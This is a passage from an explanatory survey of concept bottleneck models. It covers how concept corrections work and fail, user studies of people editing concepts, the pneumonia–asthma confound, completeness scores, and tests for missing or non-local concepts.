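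The way people answer also affects the comparison. When each question covered a whole group of attributes, halving the error took 7 of the 28 groups with the uncertainty rule and 11 with random choice. Shin and colleagues also found that a fixed number of corrections was more effective when shared across a batch of images, so that difficult images could receive more.

### Letting one correction update the rest

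In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, telling the model that a bird is mainly yellow does nothing to the value for "yellow crown". Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, have the detector predict how the concepts' scores vary together as well as the scores themselves. When someone corrects concept i, the expected score of concept j changes from μⱼ to

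μⱼ + (Σⱼᵢ / Σᵢᵢ)(ℓᵢ′ − μᵢ),

where μᵢ is the old score of the corrected concept, ℓᵢ′ is its new score, Σᵢᵢ is its variance, and Σⱼᵢ is the covariance of the two scores. Suppose "mainly yellow" has a score of −1 and "yellow crown" a score of −0.5, with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. If a correction raises the first score to 2, the second becomes −0.5 + 0.8 × 3 = 1.9. A score of −0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.38, and 1.9 to 0.87.

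The percentile method can push related concepts the wrong way here. If the detector has already given "mainly yellow" a score of 4 and the 95th percentile is 3, then confirming that the bird is mainly yellow lowers the score to 3 and makes a yellow crown less likely. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead look for a new score in the direction of the correction, within a range that is plausible under the model. Limiting the range also stops one extreme value from overriding everything detected in the picture.

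On artificial data, CUB and a set of small photographs, the proposed method gained more from the first few corrections than the alternatives did, and was about as accurate as they were without any corrections. But the "correct" values for the small photographs came from CLIP, so some corrections may not have matched the picture.

When a correction to one concept also updates related concepts, a user's mistake, such as wrongly marking a bird as yellow, affects those concepts too. Even a correct entry can mislead the model about an unusual combination, such as the yellow body and black cap of a male American goldfinch. Vandenhirtz and colleagues name uncertainty about users' answers as a problem for further research.

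*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) trains an extra network to revise all the concepts after someone corrects one. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lets corrections also update unnamed values, which hold information missing from the concept set.

### When corrections make things worse

Shin and colleagues tested corrections on CUB photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly. The corrections should have changed nothing, but they raised the error rate to more than seven times its original level because of a common practice of entering zero for any attribute that isn't visible. If a black tern's wings are hidden, a zero for "black wings" is evidence against the right species. An interface for corrections therefore needs a "can't tell" option that leaves the detector's value unchanged.

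The species-wide annotations cause another problem. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but a few have white ones. A model trained on the majority's attributes may recognise a tern with white underparts only if they are marked as black, so a user who truthfully enters "white" can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Shin and colleagues warn that the same could happen with people if a model learned to recognise members of a profession by the race of the majority.

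Corrections also can't supply information that the concept set leaves out. When Shin and colleagues hid half of the relevant concepts in artificial data, about 13 percent of the answers were still wrong after every remaining concept was corrected. On SkinCon, the error remained around 29 percent with every concept corrected. For models trained sequentially or jointly on SkinCon, corrections raised the average error. Shin and colleagues suspected that the predicted concept values carried extra information, which the corrections erased.

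Concept embedding models keep such information through a correction, but they can fail when the input differs from the training data. If a photograph is full of specks, the list of numbers that a correction selects may be unlike anything the label predictor was trained on. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. A strict bottleneck avoids this problem once every concept is corrected, because the label predictor then receives nothing from the damaged photograph.

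Corrections can also have little effect, as in some of the side-channel models described earlier. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that models gained more from correct edits and lost more from wrong ones when more of the evidence for a concept was gathered in that concept's own part of the network.

### What happened when real people made the edits

Simulations assume that someone will notice the wrong value, know the right one and bother to enter it. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 705 people recruited online. In one study, 363 participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed.

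The researchers assigned participants to one of four levels of support: no help, the model's predicted label, the label with six concepts marked as detected or not, or the same display where participants could also switch the concepts on and off and immediately see the updated label. Each participant judged ten items, eight of which the model had labeled correctly, without being told whether their answers were right. The table gives participants' accuracy in percent.

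| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Label only | 81 | 79 |
| Label and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Label and editable concepts | 83 | 83 |

On emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none. On birds, both concept displays were significantly better than no support, while the label alone was not. The differences between the three kinds of support were not statistically significant in either study, so these results don't show that concepts are better than a label.

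Seeing the concepts helped people avoid repeating some of the model's mistakes. When the model misclassified an email, participants who saw its concepts were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for those who saw only its label (p = 0.047). The bird task showed no significant difference of this kind.

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did (36 percent on emails and 35 percent on birds). Participants changed values that disagreed with the annotations more often than values that agreed, at 33 percent versus 5 percent on birds and 22 percent versus 9 percent on emails.

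Leaving out the people who never edited raises the bird accuracy in the last row from 83 to 86 percent. This is significantly higher than the label-only group's 79 percent (p = 0.049), but not significantly higher than the 82 percent of the group who saw concepts they couldn't change (p = 0.710). On emails, leaving them out doesn't change which groups differ significantly.

The 86 percent figure may overstate the benefit of editing because people chose whether to edit. Those who did may have been more motivated, while the label-only group still includes its less motivated members. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole gain, since excluding people who didn't edit brought no comparable improvement on emails. This only partly answers the concern, because extra effort may help more with unfamiliar birds than with emails. When everyone is kept in their assigned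 group, the comparison is 83 percent against 79, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.637).

Bogani and colleagues think editing helped more with birds than with emails because the bird task was harder for participants but its concepts were easier to judge. Two of the researchers independently annotated the study's items and agreed on 90 percent of the bird concepts and 74 percent of the email concepts.

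Correcting concepts could also improve the email model less than the bird model. On its full test set, the email model was right 92.3 percent of the time with its own concept values and 93 percent with the annotated ones. The bird model was right 81.4 percent of the time with its own values and 100 percent with the annotated ones. A participant who entered every bird concept correctly could therefore have relied on the model's label, but even the participants who edited concepts were wrong 14 percent of the time.

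The bird study's design favoured editing in other ways. The researchers used only two species and six concepts, picked photographs that showed all the relevant parts, and checked the annotations by hand. With 200 species and 112 attributes, people would have far more to inspect.

The researchers also excluded 38 percent of the participants in the bird task, mostly for failing attention checks, and these failures were most common in the group without support. The people who remained in that group may have been unusually attentive, so the benefit of support could be larger than the table shows.

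### Smaller studies with doctors and card players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier, much smaller studies. In the first, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images. All could edit the model's concepts, and seven did. Those seven were right 78.6 percent of the time and the other five 78.0 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

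The doctors made 93 edits, and only 14 of them changed the model's diagnosis. The edits often improved the accuracy of the concept values but not of the diagnoses. The model was trained on SkinCon, and Shin and colleagues found that correcting every concept in that collection still left a high error rate. Good descriptions of a lesion may not have been enough for the model to diagnose it.

In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. The eight groups of 13 differed in the model's accuracy and the explanations that came with it. Players who saw concepts made better moves than those who saw only a suggestion (p = 0.042). Of the 52 who could edit the concepts, 23 did. Furby and colleagues report that editing increased players' agreement with the model but did not significantly raise their accuracy.

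Greater agreement is useful only if the model is right. In the skin study, the doctors agreed with the model on about 82 percent of the images where they edited nothing, though it was right on only 70 percent of the images in the study. They agreed slightly less often on the images where they made edits, which Furby and colleagues interpret as a sign that the doctors were better at judging when to trust the model. This is weak evidence because the doctors edited only 32 images in all.

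Bogani and colleagues criticise both the size and the design of these studies. Players had to adjust yes-or-no facts, such as whether the dealer's cards were worth ten, with a continuous slider, and it isn't clear what a value of 0.6 would mean. The skin study also had no group without help and no group that saw only a label, so it can't separate the effect of editing from the effect of having a model at all.

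### Making a correction permanent

Each of these edits applies to a single input. If the detector misses stripes whenever the light is behind the bird, someone has to correct the stripe concept in every such photograph. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) adds a memory that stores past corrections and reapplies them to similar inputs. People then have to repeat fewer corrections to the detector's output, but the memory isn't meant to fix faults in the label predictor.

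Those faults need a different kind of correction. In the earlier example of beds photographed with cats, the detector can be right about the cat and the label predictor wrong to treat it as evidence of a bed. Suppose the learned rule is to answer "bed" if

−2 + 3 (cat) + 1 (pillow) + 0.5 (headboard) > 0.

A developer can remove "cat" by setting its weight to zero. But a bed with a pillow and a headboard then scores −0.5, so the model no longer classifies it as a bed. The other weights are too small because "cat" contributed most of the score during training.

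Enouen and Galhotra therefore propose a method in which people first remove the concepts the model shouldn't rely on, and the model then retrains without them. In the example, retraining might produce the rule −1 + 1 (pillow) + 1 (headboard) > 0. The same bed now scores 1, and the model recognises it with or without a cat.

People seem reasonably good at choosing which concepts to remove from a model. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier study in which participants did this for a model whose data had changed since training. Removing the concepts participants chose worked better than removing concepts at random and only slightly worse than fine-tuning the model.

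Retraining on the same photographs can bring the problem back, though. If the concept set includes "whiskers", the classifier may come to rely on that instead of "cat". The developer can use the concept values to find training pictures of beds without cats and cats without beds, and make them count more in training. If there are too few, someone has to collect more.

Retraining only the label predictor is also not enough if the "pillow" detector has learned to respond to cats. The word "cat" will no longer appear in the explanations, but cats will still affect the answer. To check for this, the developer can test the retrained model on photographs of beds with and without cats and compare its "pillow" values and answers.

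## How the choice of concepts limits what the model can explain

A factor that the developer never included in the concept set can affect the answer without appearing in the explanations, just like the deleted "cat" concept. Explanations from a concept bottleneck model are expressed only in terms of its concepts, such as "the bone spur value raised the grade by half a point". If an outside factor is unrelated to every concept in the set, its influence is lost, and the model makes mistakes that its explanations can't account for. If the factor is correlated with a concept in the set, training attributes some of the factor's influence to that concept.

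A simple case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a patient's risk depends on two things,

risk = b + w₁ (asthma) + w₂ (intensive care),

but the records contain only asthma. Let δ be the share of asthmatic patients who receive intensive care minus the share of other patients who do. With enough records, a linear regression gives asthma the weight

w₁ + δw₂.

Suppose asthma adds 1 to the risk and intensive care subtracts 2. If 90 percent of asthmatic patients and 10 percent of the others receive intensive care, the difference δ is 0.8 and the learned weight for asthma is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. Asthma then appears to protect patients even though it raises their risk. If both groups received intensive care equally often, δ would be 0, the learned weight would be correct, and the effect of the care would look like random variation.

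Jointly trained concept detectors can absorb even more information about missing concepts, because training can change what they measure. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained knee x-ray models with only one of the ten findings as a concept. A label predictor that used the radiologists' own values for that finding had a root mean square error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the finding. The jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten findings. Their single concept value must have carried information about other signs of arthritis, which is a form of leakage, but any explanation would have attributed the whole grade to one finding. Independently trained models had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, so they lost most of that information.

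### Asthma in the pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, one of which said that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes how the team asked doctors about this rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real, because hospitals tended to admit asthmatic patients with pneumonia immediately. Many went straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The treatment worked so well that asthmatic patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. Using the rule to send them home would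 have denied them the care that had lowered their risk.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but the team decided not to use them on patients. Although the team could have corrected the networks' predictions for asthma, it couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns they had learned.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which describes 14,199 patients with 46 features. They fitted an additive model with a separate graph for each feature and ten terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a large collection of decision trees and 0.843 for logistic regression. The model also predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

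The doctors could see this error because asthma was a feature with its own graph. But the model had no graph for the cause, because its features included whether a patient came through the emergency room or from a nursing home, and not whether they went into intensive care or what treatment they received. The model could show that asthma was associated with a lower risk, but only someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma could explain why.

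Other graphs had similar problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. Most patients had a value of zero for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, because nobody had measured it or doctors had assumed it was normal. A zero lowered the predicted risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for patients who look healthy, so the feature partly reflected doctors' first impressions.

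Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as an example of what a neural network might have hidden. If pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive treatment, a network could learn that pregnancy lowers the risk. But pregnancy isn't one of the additive model's 46 features, so any such effect would have appeared in that model as a slightly lower risk for younger patients or for women. A doctor would have had much less reason to question that.

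### Editing a term and dropping a feature

Caruana and colleagues propose repairing the asthma term by either setting it to zero or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk score. Suppose an asthmatic patient's other features give a score of −2.2, and the asthma term subtracts 0.3. The predicted risk of death is then 7.6 percent. Setting the term to zero raises the risk to 10.0 percent, and redrawing the term to add 0.5 raises the risk to 15.4 percent.

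Setting the term to zero gives the patient the same risk as an otherwise identical person without asthma, a risk the doctors believed was too low. But the 0.5 in this example has to come from an expert's judgement, because the data contain few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care and don't record which ones they were.

The developer could also drop asthma from the inputs and retrain the model, which was one of the repairs the original team considered for the neural networks. Caruana and colleagues warn that, unlike setting the asthma term to zero, this can change the other graphs. The data would still include the asthmatic patients and their good outcomes, so "wheezing", "chronic lung disease" and "number of diseases" would probably take over some of the effect. Predictions for asthmatic patients would still be too low, predictions for other patients who wheeze might become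 too low as well, and the developer would no longer have an asthma graph in which to notice the problem. It is therefore safer to keep asthma in the model during training and edit its term afterwards, although the edit doesn't correct any related terms.

Recording whether each patient received intensive care would have let the model separate the two effects, if enough asthmatic patients had gone without it. But a hospital doesn't have this information yet when it decides whether to admit a patient, so the developer would have to calculate each patient's risk with intensive care set to "no".

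### What a completeness score certifies

A developer would like some warning that important concepts are missing. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a score for how well a set of concepts accounts for a trained network's performance. They calculate concept scores from the activity in one of the network's layers, then train a small network to rebuild that activity from the concept scores alone. The later layers of the original network process the rebuilt activity and produce an answer. The completeness score is

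η = (A_concepts − A_random) / (A_network − A_random),

where A_concepts is the best accuracy possible with the rebuilt activity, A_network is the original network's accuracy, and A_random is the accuracy of guessing. A score of 1 means that the concepts are enough to match the network's accuracy, and 0 means that they are no better than guessing.

For a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction, *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows how to calculate the first term without training anything:

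A_concepts = ½ + ½ Σ |E[h | c]| P(c),

where h is +1 or −1 depending on the prediction, and the sum runs over the two values of the concept c. In the phishing example, half of all emails ask the reader to open an attachment, and 60 percent of those are phishing, so the average of h for them is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. For the other half it is −1. The result is ½ + ½ (0.2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.8, the same 80 percent limit as before. If the end-to-end network is always right and guessing is right half the time, the completeness score is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. With "always answer genuine" as the baseline, which is right 70 percent of the time, it falls to 0.33. Scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same baseline.

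Concepts can be relevant even when their score is low. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model whose answer depends on whether an odd number of concepts is present, where each concept is present half the time, independently of the others. Someone who knows whether each concept but one is present can only guess the answer, so the score is 0, and adding the last concept raises it to 1. To share the credit fairly, they average the increase from adding a concept over every order in which the concepts could join the set, which in this example gives each of ten concepts a tenth of the credit.

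A high score also doesn't mean that people can understand the concepts. The large sets of random phrases described earlier would score close to 1. Yeh and colleagues therefore add a training term that rewards concepts whose closest examples resemble one another. On film reviews, four concepts found this way scored 0.97. Two of them respond mainly to negative phrases and one to strong praise. The fourth responds to phrases about the plot, which make a positive answer more likely for no obvious reason.

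The score also compares accuracy rather than individual answers. If the network and the version rebuilt from concepts are each right 90 percent of the time, the score is 1, even though they could disagree on up to 20 percent of the examples.

Whether a set of concepts is complete depends on what input the network receives. The 46 features in the pneumonia model are its entire input, so the set is complete, but it has no feature for intensive care, which is the reason for the asthma pattern.

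### The same network explained with two datasets

The dataset that supplies the concepts also affects the explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that two image collections, ADE20K and Pascal, gave almost unrelated internal directions for the same concepts. They also compared the explanations that each collection produced. For each collection, they fitted a logistic regression that predicted the same scene classifier's answers from the objects people had labelled in each picture. The table shows the concepts with the largest weights.

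| Scene | Explanation from ADE20K | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

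The classifier was the same in both columns. Someone who saw only the Pascal explanation might conclude that the classifier recognises hockey arenas by toys and roads. Those concepts probably got their weights because they happened to occur with the "hockey arena" answer in Pascal and no better concept was available.

The same thing happened when the researchers used each collection to name individual units inside the network. Of 123 units, 60 got very different names. One unit was named "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal. The name from one collection usually fitted the unit poorly in the other, which suggests that the names didn't differ just because a single unit can respond to several things.

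These explanations came from fitting concepts to an end-to-end network that had already been trained. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend doing this with a dataset that resembles the network's training data. A concept bottleneck model calculates its answer from its concept values, so a developer can read its weights directly instead of estimating them from another dataset. But its detectors still learn from a particular dataset, and its concepts are still limited to those someone labelled or proposed.

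### When a missing concept contradicts the known ones

A large network may rely on something that the human concept set lacks. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for cases where the missing concept makes the known ones appear to contradict each other. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and describes every position by its distances from the North and South Poles. The traveller expects that moving towards one pole means moving away from the other, but diving into the ocean brings them closer to both. Adding "depth" to the concept set resolves the contradiction.

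Their test uses three directions in a network's internal space. Two belong to known concepts, r and l, and the third belongs to an unnamed feature j found by a sparse autoencoder. If S is the similarity of two directions, from −1 to 1, the three are frustrated when

sign(S_rl) ≠ sign(S_rj S_lj).

For example, if two known concepts are similar, a feature that resembles one and opposes the other is frustrating. If its similarities to them are 0.6 and −0.5, its frustration is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The score for a pair of concepts is the highest frustration of any feature.

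Ordinary similarity didn't detect the problem reliably, because many directions in a network's internal space have nothing to do with the task. Parisini and colleagues therefore train an end-to-end classifier on the same internal activity and give more weight to directions that affect its answer. The similarity of directions u and v becomes

S(u, v) = uᵀFv / √(uᵀFu · vᵀFv), where F is the average of p(1 − p) g gᵀ.

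Here p is the classifier's probability for one of the two answers, g measures how the classifier's score changes with the internal activity, and the average covers examples where its prediction is uncertain.

They also calculate how a missing concept affects accuracy in a simplified linear case. The best weights for the known concepts are

φ = ψ_k + B_kk⁻¹ B_ku ψ_u,

where ψ_k and ψ_u are the true weights of the known and unknown concepts, B_kk contains the covariances among the known concepts, and B_ku contains those between known and unknown ones. With one concept of each kind, this is the formula from the asthma example, w₁ + δw₂. The best possible accuracy is

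½ + (1/π) arctan √(φᵀB_kkφ / s²),

where s² is the variation in the task score that the known concepts can't predict. Suppose both true weights are 1, and so are s² and the variance of the known concept. If the two concepts are unrelated, the best accuracy is 75 percent. A covariance of 0.5 raises it to 81 percent, and −0.5 lowers it to 65 percent. At −1, the learned weight is zero and the model can only guess. The known concept then appears to be irrelevant even though its true weight is 1.

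In 600 artificial datasets, frustration made the concept models less accurate and distorted the relations between their concept values. End-to-end classifiers were about as accurate under frustration as when the missing concept reinforced the known ones, so the task itself hadn't become harder.

The next tests used two real tasks. In one, a model had to recognise sarcastic headlines from their positive and negative sentiment, and the missing concept was the intensity of the sentiment, which rises with both. In the other, a model had to distinguish gulls from terns by their white upperparts and gull-like shape, and the missing concept was a solid wing pattern. In both tasks, adding the missing concept reduced the frustration between the first two.

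This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the artificial tests. The p-value was 0.0488, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05, and it came from ten training runs that shared most of their data. The researchers also knew the missing concept in advance and picked it because its correlations were frustrating. A developer who doesn't know what is missing would get an unnamed feature from the autoencoder and still have to work out what it means.

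The test could also miss a gap like the one in the pneumonia data, where intensive care reversed the apparent effect of asthma. Asthma and chronic lung disease probably go together, and patients with either one seem to have received more intensive care. If so, intensive care wouldn't count as frustrating, because it doesn't contradict the relation between the two conditions.

### Whether a detector responds to what its name describes

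Even with a complete concept set, a model's explanations are misleading if its value for "wing pattern" depends on something other than the wing. Margeloiu and colleagues checked this on CUB with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affect a value most. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the whole bird under both joint and independent training. For "leg colour", none of three saliency methods highlighted the leg. However, the researchers show only a few photographs and suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottleneck models.

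A more direct test is to cover the part of the picture that shows a concept and see whether the concept's value changes. A model respects locality if each concept's value depends only on the part of the input that the concept is about. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman et al., 2024) found that ordinary concept bottleneck models generally don't, and a model can still mark a concept as present when that part is hidden.

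This may not always be a mistake. A birdwatcher who sees only the head of a crow will also say that it has black wings. That guess is reasonable if the concept means "this bird has black wings", but wrong if it means "this photograph shows black wings". A model trained on CUB's species-wide labels learns the first meaning, while a person reading its explanation will probably assume the second. The difference matters most for unusual birds, such as the black terns with white underparts.

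Raman and colleagues attribute much of the problem to training data with too few combinations of concepts. If every bird with black wings also has a black tail, a detector can rely on either one and make no mistakes in training. Photographs of birds with only one of the two would force it to distinguish them. They therefore recommend large, varied datasets, as well as smaller networks and richer representations of each concept, such as those in concept embedding models, although these representations can leak more information than single values. They tested on only two real-world datasets.

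Other researchers have tried to tie each concept to a place in the image. Sinha and Zhang describe a 2024 method by Huang and colleagues that compares parts of the image with learned prototypes at different layers of the network. VLG-CBM's cut-outs serve a similar purpose. Such methods can limit a detector to the relevant part of the image, but they can't control what it responds to there. A bone-spur detector restricted to the edge of the joint could still mistake a flaw in the x-ray for a spur.

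### Explaining the model and explaining the world

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still mislead people about patients. In Koh and colleagues' example, swelling predicts arthritis but doesn't cause it. If a doctor gives a patient a drug that reduces swelling, the swelling value falls and so does the predicted grade, but the arthritis is no better. The explanation "the grade fell because the swelling value fell" is true of the model, but it wrongly suggests that the knee has improved. The drug also breaks the correlation between swelling and arthritis, so the model will be less accurate for patients who take it. Koh and colleagues note that a concept bottleneck model can represent real causes if the developer chooses the concepts appropriately, but nothing in its training requires this.

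The right pneumonia model depends on what it is used for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, argues that the original version is correct for a health insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care. Asthmatic patients are at lower risk under that care, so editing the asthma term would make the predictions worse. A doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without the usual care, so for that use the term needs to be corrected.

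Recording treatments doesn't remove the need for this kind of judgement. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features that included the drugs each patient had received. The model gave one patient a 93 percent probability of readmission. The six terms that contributed most were all drugs, including several used in chemotherapy, and together they multiplied the odds of readmission by about 4.7. The risk was probably high because the patient had a cancer that wasn't responding well to treatment, but someone who thought the drugs were causing the risk might stop them.

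Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest using a generative model to add or remove a concept in a picture, then checking whether the classifier's answer changes. This can show what causes the classifier's answer, but not what causes the disease. Researchers would have to withhold intensive care from some asthmatic patients at random to measure its effect on them directly. Caruana notes that collecting such data would be unethical, so doctors had to use their own knowledge to make up for what the records lacked.
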